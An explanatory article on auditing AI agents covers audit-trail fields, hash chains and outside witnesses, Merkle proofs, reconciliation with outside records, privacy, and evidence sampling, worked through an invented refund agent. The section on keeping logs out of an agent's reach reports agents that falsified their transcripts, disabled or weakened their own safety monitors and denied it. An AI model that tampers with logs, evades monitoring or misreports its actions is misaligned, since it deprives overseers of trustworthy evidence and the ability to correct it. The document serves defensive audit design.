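# Independent Audits of AI Agents: Audit Trails, Limited Access and Evidence Sampling

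## What an independent audit of AI agents' work involves

In an independent audit of AI agents, a reviewer from outside an organisation checks what its agents did against criteria fixed beforehand. The practice borrows from financial auditing, in which an accountant with no stake in a company checks its statements against its books. Such audits matter because companies now let agents issue payments, change code and write to customers in long series of actions, without a person approving each one, so much of the checking has to be done afterwards from records.

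An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or payment services. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, start from the wider definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which covers any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts towards goals, and which would include a thermostat if read literally. They treat agency as a matter of degree and aim their audit procedure at systems that hold credentials, call tools and act between human reviews. This includes a program that matches invoices and raises exceptions on its own, while a program that scores applications for a human to decide on needs only a conventional audit of the model.

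A run is one agent's work on one task, from instruction to finish. A transcript is the record of a single run and contains the instructions, the tool calls, the results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. An audit trail is the wider set of linked records that let an outsider reconstruct what agents did, under whose authority and with what result. It usually includes records from systems that the agent does not write to, such as a payment service's ledger. The auditee is the organisation whose agents are under review. An independent auditor works outside the auditee, judges its agents against stated criteria and has no stake in the result, though independence is a matter of degree when the auditee pays for the audit.

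In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether a system followed its policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that judgement. Auditing is reconstructing what happened and making the judgement. As a design principle, auditability requires that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The agent's developer has to build logs that record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and reasoning. The company that deploys the agent has to configure and protect those logs. Where several agents hand work to one another, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the trail continuous.

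### Why review moves to after the act

The older safeguard is approval, in which the agent proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it. This works for a handful of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's AI models, found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, probably in part because step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the steps multiply. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newer users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not simply stopped watching. The figures cover only Anthropic's products, and one of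 its own models classified the tool calls.

Human approval also becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command that was never actually run. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

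Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making that classifier the default in its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so a careful owner may catch more than 13.6%. The decline within a session is stronger evidence, although a bored tester may tire faster than an engineer. Users reject 39% of the whole plans an agent shows them, but only 3% of single requests. People apparently still exercise judgement when they see enough of the work at once, which gives some support to reviewing whole runs.

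An auditor who reviews an agent's work afterwards can find a bad payment but can't stop it, as an approver could. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still 8,000 in every million. The company still advises customers to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Responsibility is also harder to assign when nobody approved an action, because somebody has to trace it back through permissions and settings to whoever allowed it. And the auditor depends entirely on evidence recorded at the time, because, as Nian and colleagues point out, nobody can recreate it later.

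### How an audit differs from other checks

In live monitoring, a person or program watches a run as it happens and can halt it. The monitor sees only the steps taken so far and is normally the operator's own. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sort evidence by when it exists: the configuration before a run, the steps recorded so far during the run, and the record of the finished run. An auditor needs the record of the finished run to learn what the agent did, because the configuration establishes only what it could do.

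Internal reviewers may use the same records and ask the same questions as independent auditors, but they work for the organization being audited. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) says that the value of internal review for accountability depends on how much power and independence the reviewing unit has. He suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word than "audit" when a product team examines its own system.

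Testing before release puts a model through constructed tasks. Developers need it to study rare and dangerous situations before they occur, but a model may behave differently in use. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though the average effects were small. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors must therefore find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced by random samples of real interactions because they do not let auditors anticipate new problems. The disagreement is partly about purpose,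 since samples of past runs can establish what an agent did, but only tests can show how it responds to a situation that has not yet come up in use.

### An invented example: the refund agent

An online shop, invented for illustration, uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent completes 10,000 runs a week. In each run it reads one customer's request, looks up the order, decides whether to pay and, if so, instructs the payment service. No person approves the decision. Version 4 of the shop's refund policy has three rules:

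1. The agent refunds no more than the customer paid for the order, and never more than $200.
2. The agent pays only if the customer asked within 30 days of delivery.
3. The money goes back to the card or account that paid for the order.

Each rule compares two amounts, two dates or two account numbers, which a record either contains or lacks. Nian and colleagues call such rules structural and allow three outcomes for each record: comply, violate, or undecidable. If the shop's records omit delivery dates, rule 2 is undecidable, however much else the shop logs. With a rule such as "treat customers fairly", the auditor would have to argue about what it means before checking any records.

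The three rules govern only payments, so an agent that refused every customer would break none of them. An auditor can point out this gap, but a shop that worries about wrongful refusals has to write a rule against them before an auditor can check for them.

### What the auditor reviews

An audit examines the agent's permissions and access keys as well as its payments, because an agent can follow its instructions perfectly under a permission that nobody had the right to give, or with a key that gives it far more access than the task requires.

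| Subject of review | One item at the shop | What the auditor wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Authority given to the agent | The signed decision that lets the agent pay up to $200 without approval | Did someone entitled to grant this power grant it? |
| Configuration and model version | The instructions and model version in force on the day of a run | Is this the agent that the shop documented? |
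| Credentials | The key with which the agent calls the payment service | Can the key do more than refunds require? |
| Actions and their effects | A $49 refund in a transcript, and the matching entry in the payment service's ledger | Did the money move as the transcript has it? |
| Exceptions and overrides | A refund that the agent refused and an employee then paid by hand | Who overruled the agent, and on what ground? |
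| Earlier findings | The change record for a fault that the previous auditor reported | Did the repair happen, and does it still hold? |

To check credentials, Ghanem and Al-Bander would have the auditor start with an inventory of the agent's identities, tools and permissions and compare it with the systems that issue logins and store keys, so that the audit doesn't rely on the auditee's own list. Zhao and colleagues construct an example of what this can reveal, in which a law-office agent has permission to email any address although its job involves writing to one outside lawyer. Such a finding shows how the agent is configured but doesn't establish anything about what it sent.

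Exceptions deserve attention because the final action may not show the problems that came before it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log records only the sent message, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent succeeded normally or got around the rule on a retry.

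### The order of an audit

No standard yet defines a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko reported in September 2026, so people designing audits of agents follow the same steps as older kinds of assurance, starting with the criteria. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things before the verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this requirement, which is adapted from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Under that standard, a practitioner checks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. The shop's claim might be that every refund the agent paid from 2 to 8 March 2026 met version 4 of the refund policy.

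The auditor next identifies the population, which is the full set of runs or actions they want to draw a conclusion about. Here it is the week's 10,000 runs, and the auditor should confirm that number from something the agent does not write, such as the shop's queue of incoming requests. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include the population it came from, what was left out and why, and whether the collection finished. If the shop drops 400 runs that crashed, the auditor's conclusion applies only to the other 9,600.

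Then the two sides agree on access. Time-boxed access starts at a set time and ends at another unless someone renews it. The shop's auditor might be able to read refund records from Monday morning until Friday evening, when the login stops working. Purpose-bound access lets an auditor use records only to answer questions that the parties named in advance. An auditor checking refunds may not use the same records to study what customers buy or how fast employees work. Files alone may not be enough. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that access to people comes first.

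If the records are complete, a program could compare amounts, dates and accounts across all 10,000 runs. Someone still has to read transcripts to learn whether the agent looked up the right order, and reading is slow, so the auditor reads only a sample. The auditor, not the auditee, draws the sample, and its size depends on how rare a violation the auditor needs to detect.

During the review, the auditor asks five questions about each selected run, which come from Nian and colleagues: what did the agent do, under what circumstances, did it keep to the policy, who answers for the result, and how reliable are the records? The last question covers both altered and missing records. For a refund, the auditor would compare the transcript with the order system's delivery date and the payment service's ledger, which come from different sources.

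A finding states what the comparison established. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a teaching example, constructed without running an agent, in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. They first narrow the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, and to approvals that the firm's permission server recorded before sending. For one email, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server's log, which was complete for the period, held no matching permission. That email alone is enough to contradict the claim. For another, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

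One misdirected refund would also disprove the shop's claim about "every refund". Zhao and colleagues leave aside how large an error has to be before it matters. With 10,000 runs a week, a shop and its auditor may prefer to test whether violations stay below a stated rate, but they have to choose which claim to test before they examine the evidence.

The audit report states the opinion and its limits. Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems gather evidence and suggest hypotheses, but require a signature from a named human who has the authority to withhold the opinion. Even with perfect records, auditors cannot determine some things, such as what an approver understood when clicking yes.

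Auditors leave it to others to correct the problems they find. According to Diakopoulos, an audit produces information but does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. If the auditor finds refunds going to the wrong accounts, the shop has to recover the money and fix the cause, perhaps by having the payment service reject any account other than the original one. The next auditor then asks when that change was made and checks for misdirected refunds after that date.

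## What an audit trail must record, and how tampering and gaps are detected

An auditor who was absent when an agent acted must rely on the records. Which records the auditor needs depends on the claim under review, so Zhao and colleagues begin their formal analysis with the claim. The parties define the four elements of an auditable claim before anyone opens a log. The table shows these elements for rule 3 of the refund policy, which says that refunds go back to the card or account used to pay for the order.

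| What the parties fix | Entry for rule 3 |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 4, rule 3 |
| Actions and period | Every refund paid with the agent's key from 2 to 8 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log (the shop's agent software); the order records (the shop's sales system); the ledger (the payment service) |
| Decision rule | For each refund in the ledger, compare the account that received the money with the account that paid for the order |

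The entry for actions names the key because the ledger can show which key ordered a payment, but not whether the agent or an employee used it. Who writes each record matters because whoever controls the agent software can change what goes into its log. The payment service is a separate company, and the shop cannot edit its ledger.

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim about many actions. The claim is contradicted if the records show that a genuine action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. One recorded refund to a stranger's card therefore contradicts the shop's claim, even if half the other records are missing. Thousands of correct refunds don't support the claim until the auditor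 can rule out an unrecorded bad one.

Auditors need the verdict "undecidable" because a log can omit actions. Suppose the agent's log lists 6,000 refunds for the week, all to the right accounts. The agent may have paid only those refunds, or it may also have paid a stranger in a payment the log omits. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict on both. If the claim is that the agent made no other payments, "supported" would be wrong if it paid the stranger, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

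The undecidable verdict gives an auditee an incentive to lose records, because losing the right one can turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one. Zhao and colleagues have the auditor report a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, but they leave open whether missing evidence should ever count as a violation. A shop's customers or regulator could agree beforehand that a missing ledger counts as a failed audit.

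### Three conditions on the evidence

Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party writes its own records and may leave actions out, but never invents any. They also assume that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter what they write. Under these assumptions, they prove that no auditor can correctly declare a claim supported unless the evidence meets three conditions, which they call coverage, authorization and completeness.

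Coverage requires evidence that would expose any violating action the audited party left out, usually a record that the audited party does not write. The payment service's ledger provides this evidence for rule 3 if every refund goes through that service. If the agent can also issue gift cards from the shop's own system, the ledger won't show them, so either the claim must exclude gift cards or the auditor must find another record. Financial auditors use the same method when they trace confirmations from outside parties into a company's books.

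An audit trail must record authorization when a policy requires a person's approval. Rule 3 doesn't, but suppose version 5 of the policy required an employee to approve refunds above $100. The evidence would have to tie the approval to the order, the amount and the receiving account, not just show that somebody clicked "yes" at 10:04, and a system outside the agent's control would have to record it. Otherwise an agent could obtain approval for one payment and make another. In the email example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, the permission specifies the recipient and contains a fingerprint of the attachment, so it does not cover a different file. One permission can cover several documents for the same recipient, which is useful because people catch fewer dangerous requests as approvals pile up, as Anthropic's testers showed.

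Completeness is separate from integrity, which means that nobody has altered the records since they were written. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a signed log that passes every check but lists only three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. To determine which happened, the auditor needs another record that identifies the sender, such as the gateway's record of which program connected.

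The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The assumption that agents never invent records is optimistic. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face falsified parts of their own transcripts. The impossibility results still hold if agents can invent entries, because this only increases the number of histories that fit the same log. But the rule that one exception contradicts a claim becomes less reliable, so an auditor should confirm the exception in a record that the agent did not write.

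### The records of one refund

A log can list an action and still be useless. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. They also prove that a rule is undecidable if no relevant step contains a field the rule requires, as with the shop's missing delivery dates. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

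A more detailed proposal comes from two engineers at Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, have each participant record its own behaviour, so that no single observer has to be trusted with the whole history. They propose four types of record:

- Interaction records hold what users and agents exchange, including requests, approvals and refusals.
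- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, for what, and until when.
- Authorization transition records show each change in what an agent may do, such as a new permission or its expiry.
- Action records describe what happened at the point where an action took effect.

Every record has its own event number and a timestamp. It has a trace number, which all records of the same run share, and a parent number, which identifies the event that led to this one. Other fields identify who acted, on whose behalf, and under which permission. The table shows the records for one refund at the shop, where the refund agent has a second agent look up the order. All five share the trace number T-118.

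| Event | Type | Writer | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interaction | The shop's chat system | none | On 4 March, a customer asks for a refund on order 7731 |
| 2 | Delegation | The refund agent | 1 | The lookup agent may read order 7731 until 10:30 |
| 3 | Action | The order system | 2 | The lookup agent reads the order: $49, paid with card A, delivered 20 February |
| 4 | Authorization transition | The shop's permission server | 1 | The refund agent may pay up to $49 on order 7731 |
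| 5 | Action | The payment service | 4 | $49 paid to card A, refund number R-5520 |

An auditor can start at the payment and follow the parent numbers back to the permission and the customer's request. The auditor needs the amounts in events 3 and 5 to check rule 1, the dates in events 1 and 3 to check rule 2, and the cards in events 3 and 5 to check rule 3. If the payment service doesn't store the shop's trace number, the refund number can link the ledger to the agent's log. Without either number, the auditor has to match payments by amount and time, but several customers may receive $49 within the same minute.

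The details in event 5 are easy to leave out. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample action record, which is only illustrative and uses placeholder field names, shows that an agent created a calendar event but not the event's date or guests. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in a different draft standard for agent identity, whose seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not settings such as its recipient. If the shop followed either model literally, event 5 would show that the agent paid a refund but not the amount or the card, and an auditor could not check rules 1 and 3.

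An audit trail also needs to record failed attempts and skipped steps. If a log contains no record of a policy check, an auditor can't tell whether the check never ran or ran without being recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems might mark the beginning and end of each phase, but they treat this as an open measurement problem.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz wrote their proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The proposal is not itself a standard, so companies can use the design but don't have to follow it. The May 2026 version is an individual draft, which they replaced on 7 September with *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026). The new draft expires in March 2027 unless they renew it. They and Pam Dingle of Microsoft had also asked the IETF for a session to form a working group, in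 *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the IETF declined on 6 July, according to the request's document history.

The draft also leaves practical questions open. It builds on OAuth, a widely used standard in which a server issues limited permissions to software. In a reply to the proposal, the engineer Kieran Sweeney (2026) asked how the chain of delegation is preserved when a step uses something other than OAuth, such as a browser cookie or a plain access key. The refund agent has this problem if it calls the payment service with such a key, because the key alone does not show who delegated the task.

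### Hash chains

The auditor needs to know whether anyone has changed the records. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current record and on the fingerprint before it. If r_i is record number i and H is the hash function, then

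h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)

where h_0 is a fixed starting value. To see how this works, take a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the refund amount in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0, and the log contains refunds of $49, $120 and $35:

1. h_1 is 31 × 0 + 49 = 49.
2. h_2 is 31 × 49 + 120 = 1,639, which leaves 639.
3. h_3 is 31 × 639 + 35 = 19,844, which leaves 844.

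Suppose someone changes the second refund from $120 to $20 but leaves the stored fingerprints alone. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 539 instead of 639 at the second step, and 744 instead of 844 at the third. The mismatch starts at the altered record. The toy function is useless for real logs because some changes leave the fingerprint the same. For example, changing the $120 to $1,120 would also give 639. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long.

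The chain exposes a careless edit, but an operator who holds the whole log can hide a change by recalculating the chain. Suppose the $120 went to the wrong card, and the operator deletes that record and recalculates the chain from the two that remain. The first fingerprint is still 49, and the second is 31 × 49 + 35 = 1,554, which leaves 554. An auditor who receives this shorter log finds every link correct. SHA-256 would not help, because the operator can run it again on the shorter list without having to break it.

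A digital signature doesn't solve this either if the operator holds the signing key, because the operator can sign the new chain. Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. At the top level, an outsider can check who signed the log, which helps if a third party might have changed it but offers little protection against the signer.

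### Outside witnesses

A witness closes this gap by storing fingerprints of the log outside the auditee's control. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's open-source package of the same name, which writes each of an agent's actions as one line in a hash-chained file. Anyone can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. The witness only has to store two numbers from time to time, the record count and the latest fingerprint.

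If a witness had stored "3 records, 844" for the shop's log, the shortened version with "2 records, 554" would fail the check. The auditor has to get the stored numbers directly from the witness, since a dishonest operator could pass on numbers that fit the new chain. Kuan plans to fund his work with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in recommending one, but readers can check the argument for themselves using the three-record example.

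A witness can't detect changes made before a deposit. The shop completes 10,000 runs a week, or about 1,430 a day, so if the witness receives its two numbers every midnight, the operator can rewrite up to a day's runs before anyone outside holds a fingerprint of them. Hourly deposits reduce this to about 60 runs. Even continuous deposits would protect only the records the shop submitted, because a refund that the agent never logged changes neither the chain nor the witness's numbers.

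Kuehlewind and Birkholz use a transparency log as the witness in their design. The log is a service that stores signed records in an append-only sequence. It returns a receipt for each record, which establishes that the record existed by a certain time and prevents the operator from later denying its existence or contents. They don't assume that a single log is trustworthy, so they suggest registering records with several and comparing them when the stakes justify it. Their design also lets a record carry an attestation, which is evidence about the software and configuration that produced it and helps an auditor judge whether the record is authentic.

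### Merkle proofs

A plain hash chain is awkward for checking a single record. To connect record 500,000 to the latest fingerprint in a chain of a million, the auditor also needs all the later records. At five records a run, the refund agent would produce a million records in 20 weeks, and most would concern customers the auditor has no reason to look at.

A Merkle tree organises the same fingerprints so that one record is quick to check. For four records, the operator computes four fingerprints, a, b, c and d, then hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. The operator then hashes ab and cd together to get the root, a single fingerprint for all four records, which the witness stores.

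To show that the third record belongs to the tree without revealing the other three, the operator gives the auditor that record and two fingerprints, d and ab. The auditor computes c from the record, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the root from the witness.

Each additional level doubles the number of records a tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among a million takes about 20 fingerprints. With SHA-256, those fingerprints total about 640 bytes, much less than a typical transcript.

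This suits an auditor who draws a sample, because the shop cannot replace a selected transcript with a cleaner one without changing the root. The proof establishes only that a record was in the tree when the witness received the root, not that the record was true or that the tree contained everything the agent did.

### Reconciling the log with outside records

To find actions missing from the agent's log, the auditor needs a record kept by a separate system. Suppose the log for the week lists 6,000 refunds, while the payment service's ledger contains 6,003 paid with the agent's key. The auditor looks up every ledger entry in the log to find the three extra payments, then looks up every log entry in the ledger to find any refunds that the agent recorded but never paid. Comparing totals is not enough, because one missing refund and one invented refund would cancel out.

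The claim about rule 3 covers everything paid with the agent's key, so it includes the three extra payments. If the customers' original payments also went through this service, the auditor can compare the accounts and reach a verdict on all three without the agent's log. The auditor may still be unable to tell who ordered them, because the agent might have paid outside its normal route or an employee might have borrowed the key. The shop could prevent this uncertainty in future by giving employees their own keys.

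In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues tested how much a second writer adds to an agent's record. A harness is the software that drives an agent by passing instructions to its model and carrying out its tool calls. In all sixteen frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record. They then ran fourteen tasks on five harnesses and gave the records to AI models from three vendors and to a panel of people. These readers could identify what went wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but even the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to a record.

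For the second record, Zhao and colleagues kept an outside log of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's own log in both directions. They then inserted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of them, while the outside log flagged all 28. This is expected, since a hash chain seals false entries in the same way as true ones. The contrast is consistent with the formal analysis, but 28 planted faults in a test environment are too few to predict a detection rate for real deployments.

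Outside records are also incomplete. The payment service's ledger contains the amount and the account, but not the customer's request or the reason the agent paid. If the agent confused two $49 orders by the same customer on the same card, the ledger would look normal. The service also has no record of files the agent only read. Zhao and colleagues advise operators to route every consequential action through a component that the agent doesn't control, such as a gateway, and to have that component write its own record.

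The second writer's independence depends on whom the auditor doubts. A permission server run by another team in the same company is a good check on an agent, but a weaker one on the company's management, which can give orders to both teams. The payment service is a better check on management because it has its own customers and accounts to protect. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the record-keepers.

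### Engineering tests

Better records would be of little use if producing them added too much overhead. Nian and colleagues report three sets of tests on the state of existing software, the overhead of recording actions as they happen, and what auditors can recover when the logs are gone.

The researchers used Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for weaknesses without running it, to check six existing open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It found 617 security problems and rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% of the problems involved tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The researchers argue that such software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, since an attacker who can misuse a tool may also be able to corrupt the evidence of its use.

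The scan is indirect evidence about audit trails because it counted security weaknesses, not missing log fields. Only 134 of its findings were in the highest confidence tier. The six projects also include a benchmark and a simulation of human behaviour, whose developers had less reason to keep audit records than a company that handles payments.

The test of live recording used Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis inspects each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay.

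Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would flag about 72 of the shop's 6,000 legitimate refunds each week, and staff would have to deal with them. Aegis therefore requires staff time and storage in addition to causing the delay. The records identify the program that made each call, but only partly show the chain of agents behind it.

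Implicit execution tracing is a method for cases where logs are missing. While each agent writes, the system slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the key registry can detect these patterns and estimate which agent wrote which passage, even if someone has removed the names. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the right agent. In a harder test with all identifying information removed, agent-level attribution fell to 21–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods.

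That helps a little, but it is not enough to support a finding against anyone. The method also works only if the operator built the signal in before the incident. It identifies who wrote some text and roughly in what order, but not where the shop's money went. Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery can neither check a policy nor repair a falsified record, and they did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove the signal.

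None of these tests shows how well audit trails work in production. The researchers built all three tools themselves and ran them separately, mostly on open-source software or in controlled settings. They never ran a complete audit, from an agent's actions to a final verdict. Companies may keep better records than the public code suggests, or worse ones because their agents depend on several vendors and old systems.

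Zhao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Nian's, propose a more direct experiment that they have not yet run. Researchers would plant known violations in a system with complete records, then delete fields, whole entries or the independent log, and re-sign what was left. The researchers would count how often auditors reached the right verdict, which could be "undecidable", and how often auditors wrongly accused the operator.

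### Privacy and secrets

Keeping fuller records creates security and privacy risks. A refund transcript may contain a customer's name, address, card details and complaint, and a programming agent's log may contain passwords. Copying these records for an auditor gives thieves another target and can conflict with data protection laws, which require companies to limit what they collect.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. The three refund rules need two amounts, two dates and two account identifiers. They don't need the customer's complaint, but an auditor would have to read it to check whether the agent understood the request, so the shop may decide to keep full transcripts for a short period.

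An audit trail can also store a hash in place of a sensitive value. Halo-record never stores the raw arguments of a tool call, only hashes and a redacted summary. Kuehlewind and Birkholz similarly want a transparency log to accept the hash of a conversation while the company keeps the conversation itself. If the company later deletes the text, the chain remains intact, and if it gives the text to an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to check whether it is the original.

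Hashing works better for some of the refund rules than for others. Rule 3 depends on whether two accounts are the same, which an auditor can check by comparing their hashes. Rule 1 depends on whether one amount exceeds another, which hashes don't reveal, so the auditor needs the amounts themselves. Plain hashes are also easy to reverse when there are few possible values. There are only 20,001 possible refunds from $0.00 to $200.00, and anyone with a laptop can hash them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the shop would have to mix a secret key into the hash, and use the same key wherever the auditor needs to compare values.

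Redaction has weaknesses too. Halo-record finds secrets by matching common formats, so a password in an unusual format could end up in the summary. Even a perfectly redacted log reveals some information. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a registered hash discloses that an interaction took place at a certain time, and that a shared trace number lets outsiders follow a user's activity across services. They suggest encrypting the trace numbers so that only particular auditors can read them, or using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to connect the records.

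Retention periods have to be long enough for the audit. If the shop deletes its order records after 30 days and the auditor arrives in May, the auditor can't settle a claim about early March unless the payment service kept enough evidence. Nian and colleagues regard privacy as a matter of good evidence design rather than a reason to give up on auditing, but they admit they haven't established which protective methods leave records detailed enough for an audit. The privacy objection therefore stands where the policy depends on the content of a conversation, since removing the content also removes the evidence.

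### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

METR has argued that AI agents are now a threat to logs, in addition to the dishonest operators and intruders that most log protections are designed to stop. Its post "AI systems could cover up misbehavior", listed in METR's *Updates* for 6 October 2026, calls on companies to treat the tools that record and display agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to conceal evidence of what they have done.

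An agent with broad access to a computer may be able to reach the software that records it. If told to fix a noisy system, it might remove the part that sends alerts without intending to deceive anyone. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports OpenAI's disclosure that two of its agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during internal programming work, and that one had then denied it. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, but the audit evidence is damaged in either case.

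Gaps can also arise without tampering. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from its more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. This figure is for live monitoring, and a company may still log activity that it doesn't monitor. But it suggests that even a leading AI developer can have trouble bringing all its agents under one system. An auditor should therefore check how much of the agents' activity a log covers before relying on it.

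To treat the log as security-critical, the shop would give the refund agent credentials that let it add records but not change or delete them, and that give it no access to the logging settings. The shop would also send each record to a separate system immediately, require a person to approve changes to the recording software, and raise an alarm when payments continue but records stop. The alarm has to use the payment service's data, because an agent that has stopped logging produces no entry to trigger it.

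## How auditors sample agent records and what a sample can show

Once the records are complete and protected, someone still has to read them. At ten minutes a transcript, one person would need about 1,670 hours to read the refund agent's 10,000 runs from a single week. Financial auditors have the same problem with invoices and payments, so they check some of the items and draw a conclusion about all of them.

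Two standards set out how financial auditors sample records. ISA 530 is international, and national regulators publish their own editions, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which dates from 1983. Both standards were written for financial statements, so an auditor of agents applies them by analogy. But most of their reasoning is about lists and probability, so it applies to transcripts as well as invoices.

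In IAASA's edition, audit sampling means checking fewer than all the items in a population, with every item having a chance of selection. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a different conclusion from the sample than from checking every item. A larger sample reduces this risk but not non-sampling risk, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as failing to recognise an error in a document.

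Sampling also changes the claim an auditor can support. Under Zhao and colleagues' rules, an auditor can't support a claim about "every refund" without reading them all, though one bad refund in a sample is enough to contradict it. A sample can support a weaker claim, such as "fewer than 1% of runs broke the refund policy". The shop and its auditor therefore have to agree on the highest violation rate they will accept, which the standards call the tolerable rate of deviation, before anyone reads a transcript.

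### The population and the sampling unit

A sampling unit is one item in the population. For the refund agent, the unit could be a payment, a run, an order or a day. The choice affects what the auditor can find. Suppose a customer paid $300 for an order, and the agent sends two refunds of $150 in separate runs. Each payment is under the $200 limit, so an auditor who samples payments or runs may pass both. An auditor who samples orders, and looks up every payment on each, finds that the agent refunded $300.

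The unit also determines what a percentage means. About 6,000 of the week's 10,000 runs end in a refund, so a random sample of 300 runs contains about 180 refunds. If one of those refunds went to the wrong card, the error rate is 0.33% of runs but 0.56% of refunds. Both rates work out to about 33 misdirected refunds in the week, but a reader who doesn't know the unit could think 0.33% is the better result.

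Reading all of Tuesday's runs would be an example of what IAASA calls block selection. It would be convenient because the auditor could get the runs in one file, but IAASA says block selection is rarely suitable for conclusions about a whole population, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere. If a wrong price in the shop's catalogue caused bad refunds only on Thursday, Tuesday's runs would not show them. Taking every 33rd run spreads the sample over the week, provided that nothing in the list repeats at the same interval.

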